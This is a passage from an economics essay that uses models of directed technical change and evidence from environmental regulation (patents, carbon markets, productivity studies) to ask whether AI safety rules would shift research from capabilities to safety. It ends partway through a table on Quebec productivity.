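How long the policy must last depends mainly on ε. The table uses the same α of one third, so the threshold between weak and strong substitutes is 1/(1 − α), or 1.5.

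| Clean and dirty output | ε | What prevents an environmental disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Strong substitutes | 1.5 or more | A temporary subsidy, if the environment is in good enough condition at the start |
| Weak substitutes | Between 1 and 1.5 | Permanent intervention |
| Complements | Below 1 | An end to long-run growth |

When clean and dirty goods are weak substitutes, a temporary subsidy can still move all research to the clean sector. But as that sector grows, it also raises demand for dirty output, so pollution keeps rising.

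The optimistic result in the first row depends on a clean technology that can replace the dirty one, and most AI safety research doesn't offer a replacement. A test for dangerous abilities or a safeguard against misuse makes existing kinds of model less harmful, much as a filter does for a power station. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider this case, in a variant where scientists can either make machines more productive or make them pollute less. Subsidies for cleaner machines can still prevent a disaster, but they have to be permanent, and they reduce long-run growth because they draw scientists away from work on productivity. If this variant describes AI better, a safety rule would slow capability research for as long as it redirected research toward safety. The main model would fit better if someone found a less dangerous way to build AI that did the same work at a competitive price.

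Safety and capability might also be complements. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that difficulty with alignment (getting an AI system to do what its developers intend) could hold back capabilities, because nobody can make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research. When two inputs are complements, researchers turn to the lagging one without a subsidy, since its scarcity makes it valuable. A safety rule would then have less research to redirect. The bleak result in the last row of the table does not carry over to AI, because clean energy in that model does nothing to reduce the damage from dirty energy, whereas safety research is supposed to reduce the damage from capable models.

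The model also keeps the two bodies of knowledge separate, which is unrealistic for AI. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives examples of safety research that advanced capabilities and of capability research that improved safety. With such spillovers, moving researchers to safety slows capabilities less, because their safety work still contributes something to capabilities. Acemoglu and colleagues' main results still hold with limited spillovers.

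In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues add a second region and find that regulating only the "North" may be enough to avert a global disaster, provided, again, that clean and dirty output are close enough substitutes. This matters for the fear that regulation will push activity into unregulated regions. Applying these models to frontier AI is still an analogy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models AI's contribution to AI research, lists directed technical change as an extension for future work.

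### Fixed and expandable supply

In the climate model, the number of scientists is fixed, so each one added to one kind of research is taken from another. Suppose instead that the number can grow, and that frontier laboratories employ 900 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers. A rule requires them to employ 100 more on safety. Competition for staff raises everyone's pay, and for each 1% rise the laboratories cut 10 capability posts. The number of capability posts lost depends on how many new researchers each 1% rise attracts.

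| Newcomers per 1% rise in pay | Rise in pay | Capability researchers | Safety researchers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5% | 850 | 200 | 1,050 |
| 40 | 2% | 880 | 200 | 1,080 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 900 | 200 | 1,100 |

The same rule removes 100 people from capability research in the first row and none in the last. The first row is probably the most accurate over a few months. The lower rows are probably more accurate over a decade, because the field has had time to train more people.

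Computing power, which matters more as AI systems take over research, is also nearly fixed until someone builds more chips and data centres. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a fixed number of people do some research tasks, and copies of an AI model running on a fixed stock of hardware do others. A chip running a safety experiment cannot run a capability experiment at the same time, so crowding out is again one for one. But the hardware's research output can still grow, because more efficient models do more work per chip.

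The burden of a rule therefore depends on whether it requires a fixed set of tests or a fixed share of computing power. If a required set of tests takes 10% of a laboratory's computing power today, the same tests will take 5% once efficiency has doubled. A rule that reserves 10% of computing power for safety would still take 10%, though it would support twice as much safety research.

A slowdown can help safety research even if no researchers move to it from capabilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to do safety work with the systems at each level of capability. Fierce competition also encourages laboratories to put most of their human and AI labour into capabilities. On this argument, slower capability research would allow more safety work to be done before a given capability arrives.

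### Developers and the firms that adapt their models

Many AI products involve at least two firms, one that builds a general model and another that adapts it, for instance into a medical chatbot. A rule can bind either firm or both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that which firms the rule binds can determine whether safety rises or falls.

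In the simplest version of their model, the developer brings the product to a safety level g, and the adapter then raises it to a final level f. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r × f. The developer receives a share δ of it, and the payoffs are:

developer: δrf − c₀g²

adapter: (1 − δ)rf − c₁(f − g)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work, which rises faster as a firm does more of it. In the table, r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and the firms split revenue equally.

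| Minimum standard | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the adapter only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the adapter | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25 of safety, so the product reaches 0.50. A legal minimum of 0.49 for the adapter alone lowers the product's safety to 0.49. The developer knows that the adapter must meet the minimum regardless, so it stops spending on safety. The adapter then supplies all 0.49 itself, barely breaks even, and goes no further than the law requires. With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 for the adapter alone makes the product less safe. A lower standard has no effect, and one above 0.50 cannot reduce safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any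 division of revenue that gives both firms a share, some weak standard of this kind makes the product less safe.

Binding both firms to stricter standards doubles safety and raises both their payoffs. Promises alone could not achieve this, because once the developer had reached 0.50, the adapter would do best to stop at 0.75, raising its own payoff to 0.3125 and cutting the developer's to 0.125. The developer would expect this and never make the investment. The law makes both promises credible, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

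A second version of the model also includes performance. In one numerical example, standards for both firms raise safety without reducing performance. Performance can also rise, depending on how safety work and performance work affect each other's cost. When safety work makes performance work cheaper, both firms invest in safety and performance and go beyond the legal minimum. When each kind of work makes the other more expensive, investment in performance falls.

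For frontier laboratories, the warning about weak standards is more convincing than the promise of shared gains. A developer has a motive to leave safety work to its customers if only the customers are liable, which is a reason to cover developers, as the Californian, New York and Illinois laws do. Both firms gain because buyers pay for safety, which is plausible for a chatbot that gives sound medical advice but much less so for a safeguard against weapons, where the victims would mostly not be customers. A firm that adapts a model may also be unable to remove a dangerous ability from it.

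### When strict rules drive a provider out

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a similar chain with one provider and several competing customers, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer clients. The model lowers the agencies' costs but sometimes causes accidents, for example by giving wrong legal advice about a cancellation. The provider can reduce accidents for every agency by paying for more safety training, and each agency can also pay for training that reduces only its own accidents.

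Suppose that the agencies would choose a safety level of 100 without regulation, of which the provider's work supplies 40.

| Rule | Supplied by the provider | Added by each agency | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Provider must supply 70 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Provider must supply 120 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Agencies must reach 90 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Agencies must reach 120 | 40 | 80 | 120 |

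A moderate rule on the provider leaves total safety unchanged, because each agency cuts its own safety work by as much as the provider adds. The rule can still save money, since the provider does once what every agency would otherwise do separately. A rule on the agencies has no effect unless it requires more than they would choose without it.

No rule in Tsoy's model reduces safety, unlike in Laufer and colleagues' model. Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler way Laufer and colleagues treat costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests before it negotiates its fees, so if it neglects safety, it has a less valuable product to sell. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer decides what to spend after the firms have agreed how to divide the revenue.

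Strict rules can drive the provider out, however. If customers pay a subscription, the provider's profit is

mφS − C

where m is the number of customers, φ is the share of each customer's gain that the provider can win in negotiation, S is that gain after the customer has paid for accidents and its own safety work, and C is the provider's spending on safety. The provider leaves if the result is negative. Suppose that ten customers each gain $12 million and the provider captures half, which brings in $60 million. A rule that requires $70 million of safety work would drive it out, but with 20 customers it would earn $120 million and stay. A strict rule on customers works through S instead. Their extra spending reduces what they will pay for the model, and they may stop using it altogether.

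Frontier laboratories can spread the cost of safety work over a huge number of customers, so a rule is unlikely to drive them out of the world market. They might more plausibly withdraw from one small jurisdiction with unusual requirements, because only the customers there would help cover the cost of meeting those requirements.

Tsoy also finds that fines for accidents generally increase safety work but reduce profits, while subsidies increase both at public expense. Moving part of the existing liability from customers to the provider changes neither safety nor profits, because the provider simply charges more. But Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks, which are the main concern of the frontier laws. The model also assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful and that firms can buy as much of it as they want at a constant price, so safety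 work cannot crowd out capability research in the model.

### Punishing, rewarding and pacing a race

Earlier models focused on competition between developers. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models teams racing for a large prize. A careful team pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while a careless team moves at a higher speed, s. A careless team that wins has a probability p of losing everything in a disaster.

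A world of careless teams does better than a world of careful ones if (1 − p) × s is greater than 1, because the extra speed outweighs the losses. If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), this is true when p is below about 33%. When p is above about 78%, the danger leads teams to choose caution on their own. Between those two values, everyone would be better off if all teams were careful, but careless teams win the races and others copy them.

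Han and colleagues then let careful teams give up some of their own speed to slow careless rivals (punishment) or to speed up other careful teams (reward). In the middle range of risk, punishment usually works at least as well as reward. At low risk, however, punishment that greatly slows rivals while barely slowing the punisher also suppresses fast development that would have benefited everyone, and rewards do not. They therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and punishment when it is clearly high.

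A follow-up paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), offers a way to avoid punishing harmless risk-taking. Teams may promise to be careful, and only those that break the promise face a penalty. California's SB 53 also holds developers to standards they write themselves, but large developers can't opt out.

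Both papers' findings on over-regulation depend on the assumption that the only harm from a disaster is that the careless developer loses its winnings. This assumption poorly fits the catastrophes in SB 53, which could kill dozens of people outside the company. Counting those victims would lower the level of risk at which society prefers caution, so strict rules would be less likely to do harm than in the model.

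In newer race models, everyone shares the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a response to Amodei's call for pacing, models two firms that each choose a speed between a complete pause and a full race. If the leading firm's technology goes beyond what current safety measures can handle, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. In one possible arrangement, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. According to the survey of earlier work in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), firms in this kind of race can keep racing permanently if the risk is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities.

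The model's shared danger and small number of competitors fit frontier AI fairly well. But its two firms choose only how fast to go and cannot move researchers from capability to safety, so it explains a voluntary slowdown better than redirection. The same survey describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that includes such a shift. In that model, when an industry with a fixed pool of resources splits into more competing firms, more of the pool goes into speed.

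## Patents and research spending under environmental rules

Pollution laws have existed long enough for economists to have tested whether firms move their research towards a regulated problem, as these models and the weak Porter hypothesis predict. Most of the tests measure either firms' research spending or the number of patents they obtain.

Jaffe and Palmer ran one of the first studies of how environmental rules affect research spending. They followed American manufacturing industries from the mid-1970s to 1991 and found that a 1% rise in an industry's pollution-control costs was associated with about 0.15% more company spending on research afterward. At that rate, an industry that spends $1 billion a year on research would spend about $15 million more on it after a 10% rise in its pollution-control costs.

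This result comes from comparing each industry with its own past. When Jaffe and Palmer compared industries with one another, those with high pollution-control costs did less research for their size, because high-tech industries tend to spend less on controlling pollution. That gap reflects differences between industries such as steel and electronics, not an effect of the law. The response also varied widely by industry. Jaffe and Palmer tried two measures of past pollution-control costs, and on both, research rose significantly in a third of the 24 industries and fell significantly in only one, fabricated metal products.

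The total number of patents did not change significantly, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a large change. When pollution-control costs rose by 10%, the estimated effect on an industry's patents the next year was between a 0.5% fall and a 0.2% rise, while research spending rose by 1.5%. The extra research may have produced few patentable inventions, or displaced research that would have produced some. The patents may also have gone to equipment suppliers in other industries.

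Studies that count only environmental patents are more encouraging. Jaffe and Palmer describe one by Lanjouw and Mody, who found that environmental patents rose a year or two after compliance costs did. Several later studies, including David Popp's 2006 work on sulphur and nitrogen standards, also found that environmental policy affects the direction of research. Energy prices have a similar effect. In a summary of his research for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Popp reports that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually brings 3.5% more energy patents.

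The two sets of findings are compatible. An industry might obtain 1,000 patents a year, 20 of them environmental, until a new rule raises the environmental ones to 30. If the number of other patents stays the same, the total rises to 1,010, a 1% increase that could easily be missed among ordinary fluctuations. If the ten new patents replace ten others, the total stays at 1,000. A researcher who counts only environmental patents will report a 50% increase in both cases. That increase is enough to support the weak version, but it doesn't show whether the rule added research or merely moved it. To find out, a researcher has to track both kinds of patent at the same firms.

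### Extra patents under the European carbon market

Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, studied the European Union's carbon market. Since 2005, some 12,000 power stations and industrial plants have had to hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit, and their owners can trade them.

The law covers plants above a certain size, whatever the size of the firm that owns them. A firm whose glass furnace can melt slightly more than 20 tonnes a day needs permits, while a very similar firm with a slightly smaller furnace doesn't. This allowed Calel and Dechezleprêtre to match 3,428 regulated firms with 4,373 unregulated ones in the same country and industry, with similar age, turnover and earlier patenting. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how patenting changed in the two groups between 2000–2004 and 2005–2009.

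| Estimated effect of the carbon market, 2005–2009 | Matched regulated firms (3,428) | All regulated firms (5,568) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra low-carbon patents | 84 | 183 |
| Increase in these firms' low-carbon patents | 36.2% | 9.1% |
| Increase in these firms' other patents | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Increase in all low-carbon patents at the European Patent Office | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Calel and Dechezleprêtre estimate that the matched firms, which filed 316 low-carbon patents, would otherwise have filed 232. The increase could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 69%. Other patents also rose slightly, so the new research did not crowd out the old at these firms. The added patents still redirected the firms' research, raising the low-carbon share of their patents from about 1.4% to 1.9% on these figures.

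The response was also larger than earlier experience suggested. The carbon price averaged about €10 in those years and was often close to zero. Calel and Dechezleprêtre calculated from inventors' past responses to energy prices that such a price would raise low-carbon patenting by less than 2%. Firms may have been reacting to the higher prices they expected later, just as AI laboratories may act because they expect a law.

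Crowding out may have been absent partly because governments gave firms many of their permits free. Calel and Dechezleprêtre suggest that the resulting windfall profits could have paid for research projects that firms had previously put aside. An AI safety rule would not normally provide such a windfall.

The figures for all regulated firms are less reliable than those for the matched firms, because they depend on the assumption that the unmatched firms, for which there was no suitable comparison, responded in the same way. That is a large assumption, since the unmatched firms filed about six in seven of the regulated firms' low-carbon patents. Suitable comparisons are even harder to find for frontier AI developers.

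The estimated effect depends heavily on which firms are used for comparison. Calel and Dechezleprêtre credit the carbon market with 183 extra low-carbon patents, but they would have credited it with 585 if they had compared the regulated firms with all 30 million unregulated firms in their data. They attribute only about 2% of the boom in low-carbon patenting after 2005 to the carbon market, and even the larger number would have been a small part of that boom. They also looked at 12,000 firms that probably supplied technology to the regulated firms or bought it from them, and found no convincing sign of a gain or a loss among them.

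Calel (2020), in *Adopt or Innovate*, found that regulated British firms increased their research spending as well as their low-carbon patenting. This makes it less likely that the firms had only become more willing to patent what they already did. But they did not necessarily emit less carbon per unit of output in the short term. In AI, too, a rule could produce more safety research some time before it produced safer models.

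### Where new research displaced old

*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) found that when fuel prices rose, car makers patented more "clean" technology (electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles) and less "dirty" technology (internal combustion engines). The data cover 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005.

Aghion and colleagues used the price of fuel, including tax, as a proxy for a carbon tax. Fuel prices changed differently across countries, mostly because of taxes, and firms differed in how exposed they were to each country's prices. For example, a firm with two thirds of its earlier patents in the United States and one third in Germany was more exposed to American prices than to German ones. The researchers could therefore compare firms that faced different price changes in the same year.

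A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. In 2005 there were about 60 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones, so for every 100 dirty patents, a price increase of that size would have added roughly six clean patents and removed roughly six dirty ones. Over the whole period, dirty patents were almost three times as common as clean ones, so the same increase would have removed more patents than it added.

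For climate policy this displacement is welcome, as some displacement of capability research would be to Amodei.

The dirty category includes patents for making ordinary engines burn less fuel, and the effect of fuel prices on these patents was too small to distinguish from zero. Higher fuel prices make an efficient engine more valuable, but they also shrink the market for engines that burn fuel. A very strict AI rule could similarly make a good safeguard for existing models worth more to a laboratory while reducing the number of models that need one.

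Aghion and colleagues tested regulation as well as fuel prices, using a measure of how strictly each country limited exhaust pollutants. Stricter limits had no significant effect on clean or dirty patents. This is some evidence that direct rules don't affect innovation, but it isn't conclusive, because the measure was a simple score from 0 to 5 and manufacturers can often meet an exhaust limit by treating the fumes from an ordinary engine instead of working on electric cars.

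The strongest sign of harmful crowding out comes from energy companies. In *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, a working paper later published in a journal, Popp and Newell (2009) first studied whole industries. They found that a rise in energy research did not take money away from industries that do little of it, such as food. They wrote on the economics site VoxEU that the data were too weak for a definite conclusion about industries that do perform energy research.

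Popp and Newell therefore turned to the patents of individual firms from 1970 to 1999. Among 31 firms active in alternative energy, each additional energy patent was associated with a drop of slightly more than one in other patents, which, taken literally, means complete crowding out. But the estimate was statistically significant in only a few versions of the analysis. The variables they used to separate the effect of energy research from other influences on a firm's patenting, such as a good year for sales, were also weak predictors. They found no crowding out among 13 firms with car patents, but they had less than half as much data for those firms.

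They then asked what had been lost, using 12 oil companies from the sample. In years when alternative energy made up a larger share of these companies' patents, oil refining tended to make up a smaller one, with a correlation of −0.70. Drilling showed a similar pattern during the energy crisis and its aftermath. Some of this is arithmetic, because one share cannot rise unless another falls. The actual numbers of patents in the different fields tended to rise and fall together.

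Later inventors cited the alternative energy patents more often than these firms' other patents, which suggests that the alternative energy patents were more useful to society. But they were no more valuable than the patents they seem to have displaced. A policy that moved researchers from refining to alternative energy would therefore leave the quality of invention about the same, so the case for it would rest on the benefit to the climate.

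Popp and Newell think crowding out is most likely when a firm cannot finance all the profitable research open to it. This would help explain why they did not find it among car makers, which were larger than the energy firms, and is also consistent with the windfalls in the carbon market. They also mention a survey of Austrian firms that had to meet new limits on solvent fumes and similar chemicals. Most of the firms had cancelled or postponed other research projects to make room for environmental ones. Managers' recollections are weaker evidence than patent records, but the survey concerns a binding rule rather than a price.

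Frontier laboratories raise enormous sums, but they cannot quickly get more skilled researchers or computing power. The evidence from the energy firms and the Austrian survey is therefore probably a better guide than the carbon market to the first year or two of a demanding AI rule.

### Publication bias and measures of strictness

*Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined 58 papers from around the world and found that environmental regulation generally increases green innovation. The results varied with the type of country and with whether researchers had studied firms or larger units. The finding supports the weak version of the hypothesis, but because the outcome was green innovation, it doesn't show how much other research was lost.

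Pooling cannot correct for unpublished studies. Suppose a rule truly raises green patenting by 2%, and chance typically moves a study's estimate two percentage points up or down. If journals accept only statistically significant increases, they will publish about one study in six, and those studies will report an average increase of about 5%. Pooling 58 of them would also give about 5%, with a narrow margin of error. Nobody knows how severe this problem is in research on environmental rules. Journals did publish Jaffe and Palmer's finding of no effect on total patents, so they don't reject every null result, but the average published effect is probably too high.

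Weak study design is a separate problem. *Investigating environmental regulation effects on technological innovation*, a review of 1,276 estimates from 49 studies, tested 41 features of the studies as possible explanations for their conflicting results. One that mattered consistently was whether the researchers had ignored endogeneity, which here means that innovation and regulation may influence each other or share a cause. For example, a government may tighten a pollution limit because industry has just invented a cheap filter, and researchers who overlook this will wrongly credit the limit with the invention.

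The newest attempts to deal with this problem have had mixed success. Mansouri and Tounsi (2026), in *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*, studied 48 countries from 1995 to 2021 and found that environmental taxes raise research spending in developed economies but have little effect in developing ones. To isolate the effect of the taxes, they predicted each country's taxes from its past carbon dioxide emissions. This works only if past emissions affect research solely through taxes. That is doubtful, because a country with high emissions often has a lot of heavy industry, which affects how much research its firms do whatever the tax rate.

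Fabrizi, Gentile and colleagues (2024) also support the weak version in *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness*. They find that regulation increases innovation more in countries whose economies pollute more. One would expect this if firms research a problem when it is expensive for them. The finding also suggests that an average across countries or industries may poorly predict the effect in any one of them.

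All such studies need a measure of how strict a rule is, and the available measures are crude. Jaffe and Palmer used compliance costs, which depend on the firm's response as well as on the rule. A company that finds a cheap way to comply will therefore appear to face a milder rule than one that wastes money. An extremely strict rule might even lower the measured cost by closing the worst plants. Jaffe and Palmer's data also left out rules about products, such as exhaust limits for new cars.

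Random errors in measuring strictness usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so they cast more doubt on findings of no effect, such as the one for exhaust limits, than on positive findings. Publication bias tends to make effects look larger. The carbon-market study is less vulnerable to the measurement problem than most, because a plant either needs permits or does not. Its result and the similar pattern among car makers make it fairly safe to conclude that environmental policy increases environmental invention. There is much less evidence on displacement, and the direction of the effect varies among firms.

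### What patents capture and miss

Economists rely on patents to measure research because companies rarely publish research spending by purpose, whereas a patent names its owner, gives a date and describes the invention. Patent counts also track research spending fairly closely across firms.

Sorting patents by purpose takes considerable work. As Calel describes, examiners at the European Patent Office and outside experts repeatedly refined searches for low-carbon technology until an algorithm could find such patents. The office introduced the resulting category in 2010. A similar category for AI safety would be harder to define, because safety research and capability research overlap.

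Patents are also hard to sort by industry. Jaffe and Palmer give the example of a digital controller for fuel injection invented at General Motors, which the patent office would probably credit to the electronics industry. They add that pollution-control inventions are often part of equipment that one industry makes and another uses.

A few patents are worth a great deal but most are worth very little, so Aghion and colleagues tried to screen out the trivial ones by counting only inventions patented in all three of the main markets. This left about 6,400 of some 214,000 clean patent applications. A simple count of patents can also fall while useful work continues. In 1995, tradable permits replaced the older rules on sulphur dioxide from American power stations. Patents for controlling the gas then declined steeply, but more of them improved the efficiency of the scrubbers that remove it.

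Patent records also take years to show a response. In Popp's energy data, the resulting patents came an average of 3.7 years after a change in prices. Patent offices then generally keep an application confidential for 18 months, and may take years to grant it. When Jaffe and Palmer collected their data in 1992, so many applications from 1989 were still undecided that the total for that year was visibly too low.

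Some firms file patents to block a competitor or to gain bargaining power in a licensing dispute, and others may file to impress investors or regulators. A new environmental rule could encourage such filings, raising the patent count without any additional research. Patent counts can also miss real innovation. A company that improves a process inside its own factory may keep it secret, because a patent would reveal the method to competitors who might use it undetected. This is a particular weakness in tests of the Porter hypothesis, since many of the gains Porter had in mind were process improvements. Jaffe and Palmer looked separately at industries that patent a high proportion of processes and still found no effect, but that test could not detect improvements that firms had kept secret.

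### Why patents are a poor gauge of frontier AI

Nearly all these weaknesses are worse for frontier AI. A laboratory's best results may first appear as a better model, and users can see what the model does but not how the laboratory trained it. Secrecy protects training methods well because competitors cannot take a model apart as they could a catalytic converter. Patents protect these methods less securely than they protect machines, since the United States and Europe limit patents on abstract ideas and mathematical methods.

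The delays would make patents nearly useless for judging a recent law. If a laboratory applied in September 2026 to patent a safety test it had developed because of California's SB 53, the application would normally become public in about March 2028.

Counting research papers would solve some of these problems but could overstate safety's share of research. Laboratories have good reasons to keep capability research secret and to publish safety research, which can improve their reputation and is more useful if competitors adopt it. Suppose a laboratory completes 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects in a year, and publishes nine of the capability projects and eight of the safety projects. Safety is 10% of its research but 47% of its papers. If a transparency law then makes it publish the other two safety projects, it publishes 25% more safety papers without doing any additional research.

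Some valuable safety work leaves no public trace. A team may test a model for dangerous abilities, find one, and persuade the laboratory to delay the release or train the model differently. The laboratory might describe this in a risk report, or only in an internal memo. The most direct measure of redirection would be internal data on how many researchers and how much computing power a laboratory assigns to each kind of work. Embedded evaluators could in principle collect those figures, but they would need to check the laboratory's own labels for its projects.

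## Firm productivity under environmental rules

The strong Porter hypothesis says that rules often pay for themselves, and even a genuine increase in safety research would not show that a rule had done so. Economists usually test the hypothesis by measuring total factor productivity (TFP), the output a firm gets from a given quantity of labour, capital, materials and energy. If a factory makes 3% more goods from the same inputs, its TFP has risen by 3%.

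### What the measure leaves out

Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, explain why a pollution rule tends to lower TFP. A scrubber that cleans a chimney's fumes is part of the factory's capital, and the officer who handles environmental compliance is part of its workforce, but neither makes anything the factory can sell. Their model has only labour and capital:

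TFP = A × u^α × v^(1 − α)

Here A is how well the factory turns the inputs it uses for production into goods, u is the share of its labour used for production, v is the share of its capital used for production, and α is the weight of labour. Suppose α is two thirds, and a rule diverts 1% of the labour and 6% of the capital to compliance. TFP then falls by 2.7%, although A has not changed. The strong version is true of this factory only if the rule also prompts an innovation that raises A by more than about 2.8%.

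The formula does not count cleaner air as output. Suppose the factory's yearly output falls from $100 million to $97.3 million while its neighbours' health improves by an amount worth $5 million. If economists included that benefit, total output would be $102.3 million, and productivity would have risen by 2.3%. Leaving it out is right when testing the strong version, which concerns the firm's own costs and returns, but a fall in measured productivity doesn't show that society is worse off.

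Some of the productivity loss may be more than an accounting effect. Berman and Bui (1998), in *Environmental Regulation and Productivity*, point out that spending on pollution control may crowd out investment that would have made a factory more efficient. Gray and Shadbegian found signs of this at American paper mills.

The uncounted output of AI safety work would mostly be prevented harm. Suppose a laboratory spends $300 million a year on tests and safeguards, which cut the yearly chance of an accident costing other people $100 billion from 1% to 0.5%. The expected benefit is $500 million a year, but the laboratory's accounts would show only the $300 million spent. If productivity were measured as model improvement per unit of computing power, every chip used for safety tests would lower it. Other uncounted outputs include warnings that help rival laboratories and evidence that helps governments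 write better rules.

The benefits of AI safeguards are much harder to value than those of clean air. Researchers can measure air pollution in two counties and compare death rates, but they cannot observe how many AI disasters a safeguard prevented.

### American factories under the Clean Air Act

Early studies mostly found losses. Gollop and Roberts (1983) studied 56 American electricity companies that burned fossil fuels, and found that limits on sulphur dioxide badly hurt their productivity growth between 1973 and 1979. The effect is usually given as 44%, but later authors disagree about what that is a percentage of. Dechezleprêtre and Sato write in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* that the limits reduced productivity growth by 44%, while Berman and Bui write that regulation caused 44% of the slowdown in growth. If growth had slowed from 2% a year to 1.5%,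 for example, the first reading would imply a loss of 1.2 percentage points a year and the second a loss of 0.2.

Greenstone and colleagues used far more data, nearly 1.2 million yearly observations of American factories from 1972 to 1993. Under the Clean Air Act, the federal government decides every year whether each county meets its limits on ozone, sulphur dioxide, carbon monoxide and particulates. If a county fails on one of these pollutants, plants there that emit a lot of it face much stricter rules. The researchers could therefore compare the same plant in years when its county passed and years when it failed. They also compared it with cleaner plants in the same county to account for local events such as a recession. Wind made the comparison more convincing because it can carry pollution hundreds of miles and make a county fail regardless of what its own factories do.

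Among polluting plants that stayed open, the strict rules lowered productivity by about 2.6%. The estimated loss was 4.4% in a more detailed version of the analysis.

The 2.6% figure leaves out plants that closed, which were probably among the worst affected. Heavy polluters were about a tenth more likely to close when their county failed. Nobody can observe how productive a closed plant would have been, so Greenstone and colleagues assumed only that it would have been less productive than the typical plant. Suppose 101 plants face a rule and six close. Ranked from least to most productive, the middle plant of the 95 survivors is the 48th. With the six closed plants added at the bottom, the middle plant of the whole group is the 45th survivor, which is slightly less productive. A correction of this kind raised the estimated loss to about 3.3%.

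Higher prices also hide part of the loss. For most industries the census data record a plant's revenue rather than the quantity it makes, so a plant that charges more looks more productive. The data do record quantities for ready-mixed concrete. In counties that failed, concrete plants' revenue for a given quantity of inputs fell by only 0.6%, but their prices rose by 2.7%. Their output from those inputs therefore fell by 3.3%, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. After correcting for both closures and prices, Greenstone and colleagues estimated the loss for polluting plants at 4.8%, worth about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, or 8.8% of manufacturing profits.

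Both corrections would matter in AI. A study of the laboratories still at the frontier some years after a rule took effect would miss any that had dropped out, and a laboratory that raised its prices to cover safety tests might seem to have lost no productivity.

The average effect also hides large differences between industries. Makers of organic chemicals lost about 17% of their productivity, while pulp and paper mills gained 2.5%. The strong version may therefore be true of some industries, but Greenstone and colleagues describe the idea that environmental rules are costless or even beneficial for regulated firms as "contradicted by the available data".

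Regulators in those years generally told plants which equipment to install, so the study did not test the flexible rules that Porter favoured. Greenstone and colleagues note that the Clean Air Act greatly improved the air and reduced illness and death. They do not claim that it was a mistake, and they say that nobody had yet fully tallied its costs and benefits.

### Losses that faded or reversed

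Porter expected innovation to take time, so a study that covers only the first year of a rule may measure the cost but miss the gain. A well-known example is the oil refineries of Los Angeles, a region with some of the worst air and strictest rules in the United States. The local air-quality agency tightened those rules sharply between 1979 and 1992. Berman and Bui (2001) compared the region's refineries with those elsewhere. Complying with each new rule cost a refinery about $3 million, and each later tightening cost about $5 million more. Yet between 1987 and 1992, productivity rose sharply at the Los Angeles refineries while it fell at those elsewhere.

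The Los Angeles refineries are good evidence that expensive rules need not do lasting damage to productivity, but weaker evidence that such rules raise it. The refineries had fallen behind mostly before the local rules began, so the rules did not cause most of that decline. By 1992 the refineries had recovered to the national average. Later reviews describe them as more productive than other American refineries, but this overstates the working paper's result.

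Refining may also be unusual. In Greenstone and colleagues' data, refineries gained productivity under carbon monoxide rules and lost it under sulphur dioxide rules, and the overall effect was close to zero.

If the changes in Los Angeles were profitable, refineries elsewhere should have copied them. Berman and Bui suggest that they didn't because of uncertainty. A firm that cannot reverse an investment may prefer to wait until it knows more, even if the investment would probably be profitable. A rule removes the option of waiting, which can help or hurt the firm, depending on how the investment turns out.

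The clearest case of a productivity loss turning into a gain comes from Quebec. Lanoie, Patry and Lajeunesse followed 17 manufacturing sectors there from 1985 to 1994 in *Environmental Regulation and Productivity* (2001 working paper, published in a journal in 2008). They measured the strictness of regulation by a sector's investment in pollution-control equipment as a share of its total costs. The table applies their estimates to a sector where that share rises by 0.1 percentage points, for instance from 0.2% to 0.3%.

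| Year | Effect on productivity growth, in percentage points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the increase | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| One year later | +0.04 | −0.22 |
| Two years later | +0.33 | +0.10 |
| Three years later | +0.33 | +0.43 |

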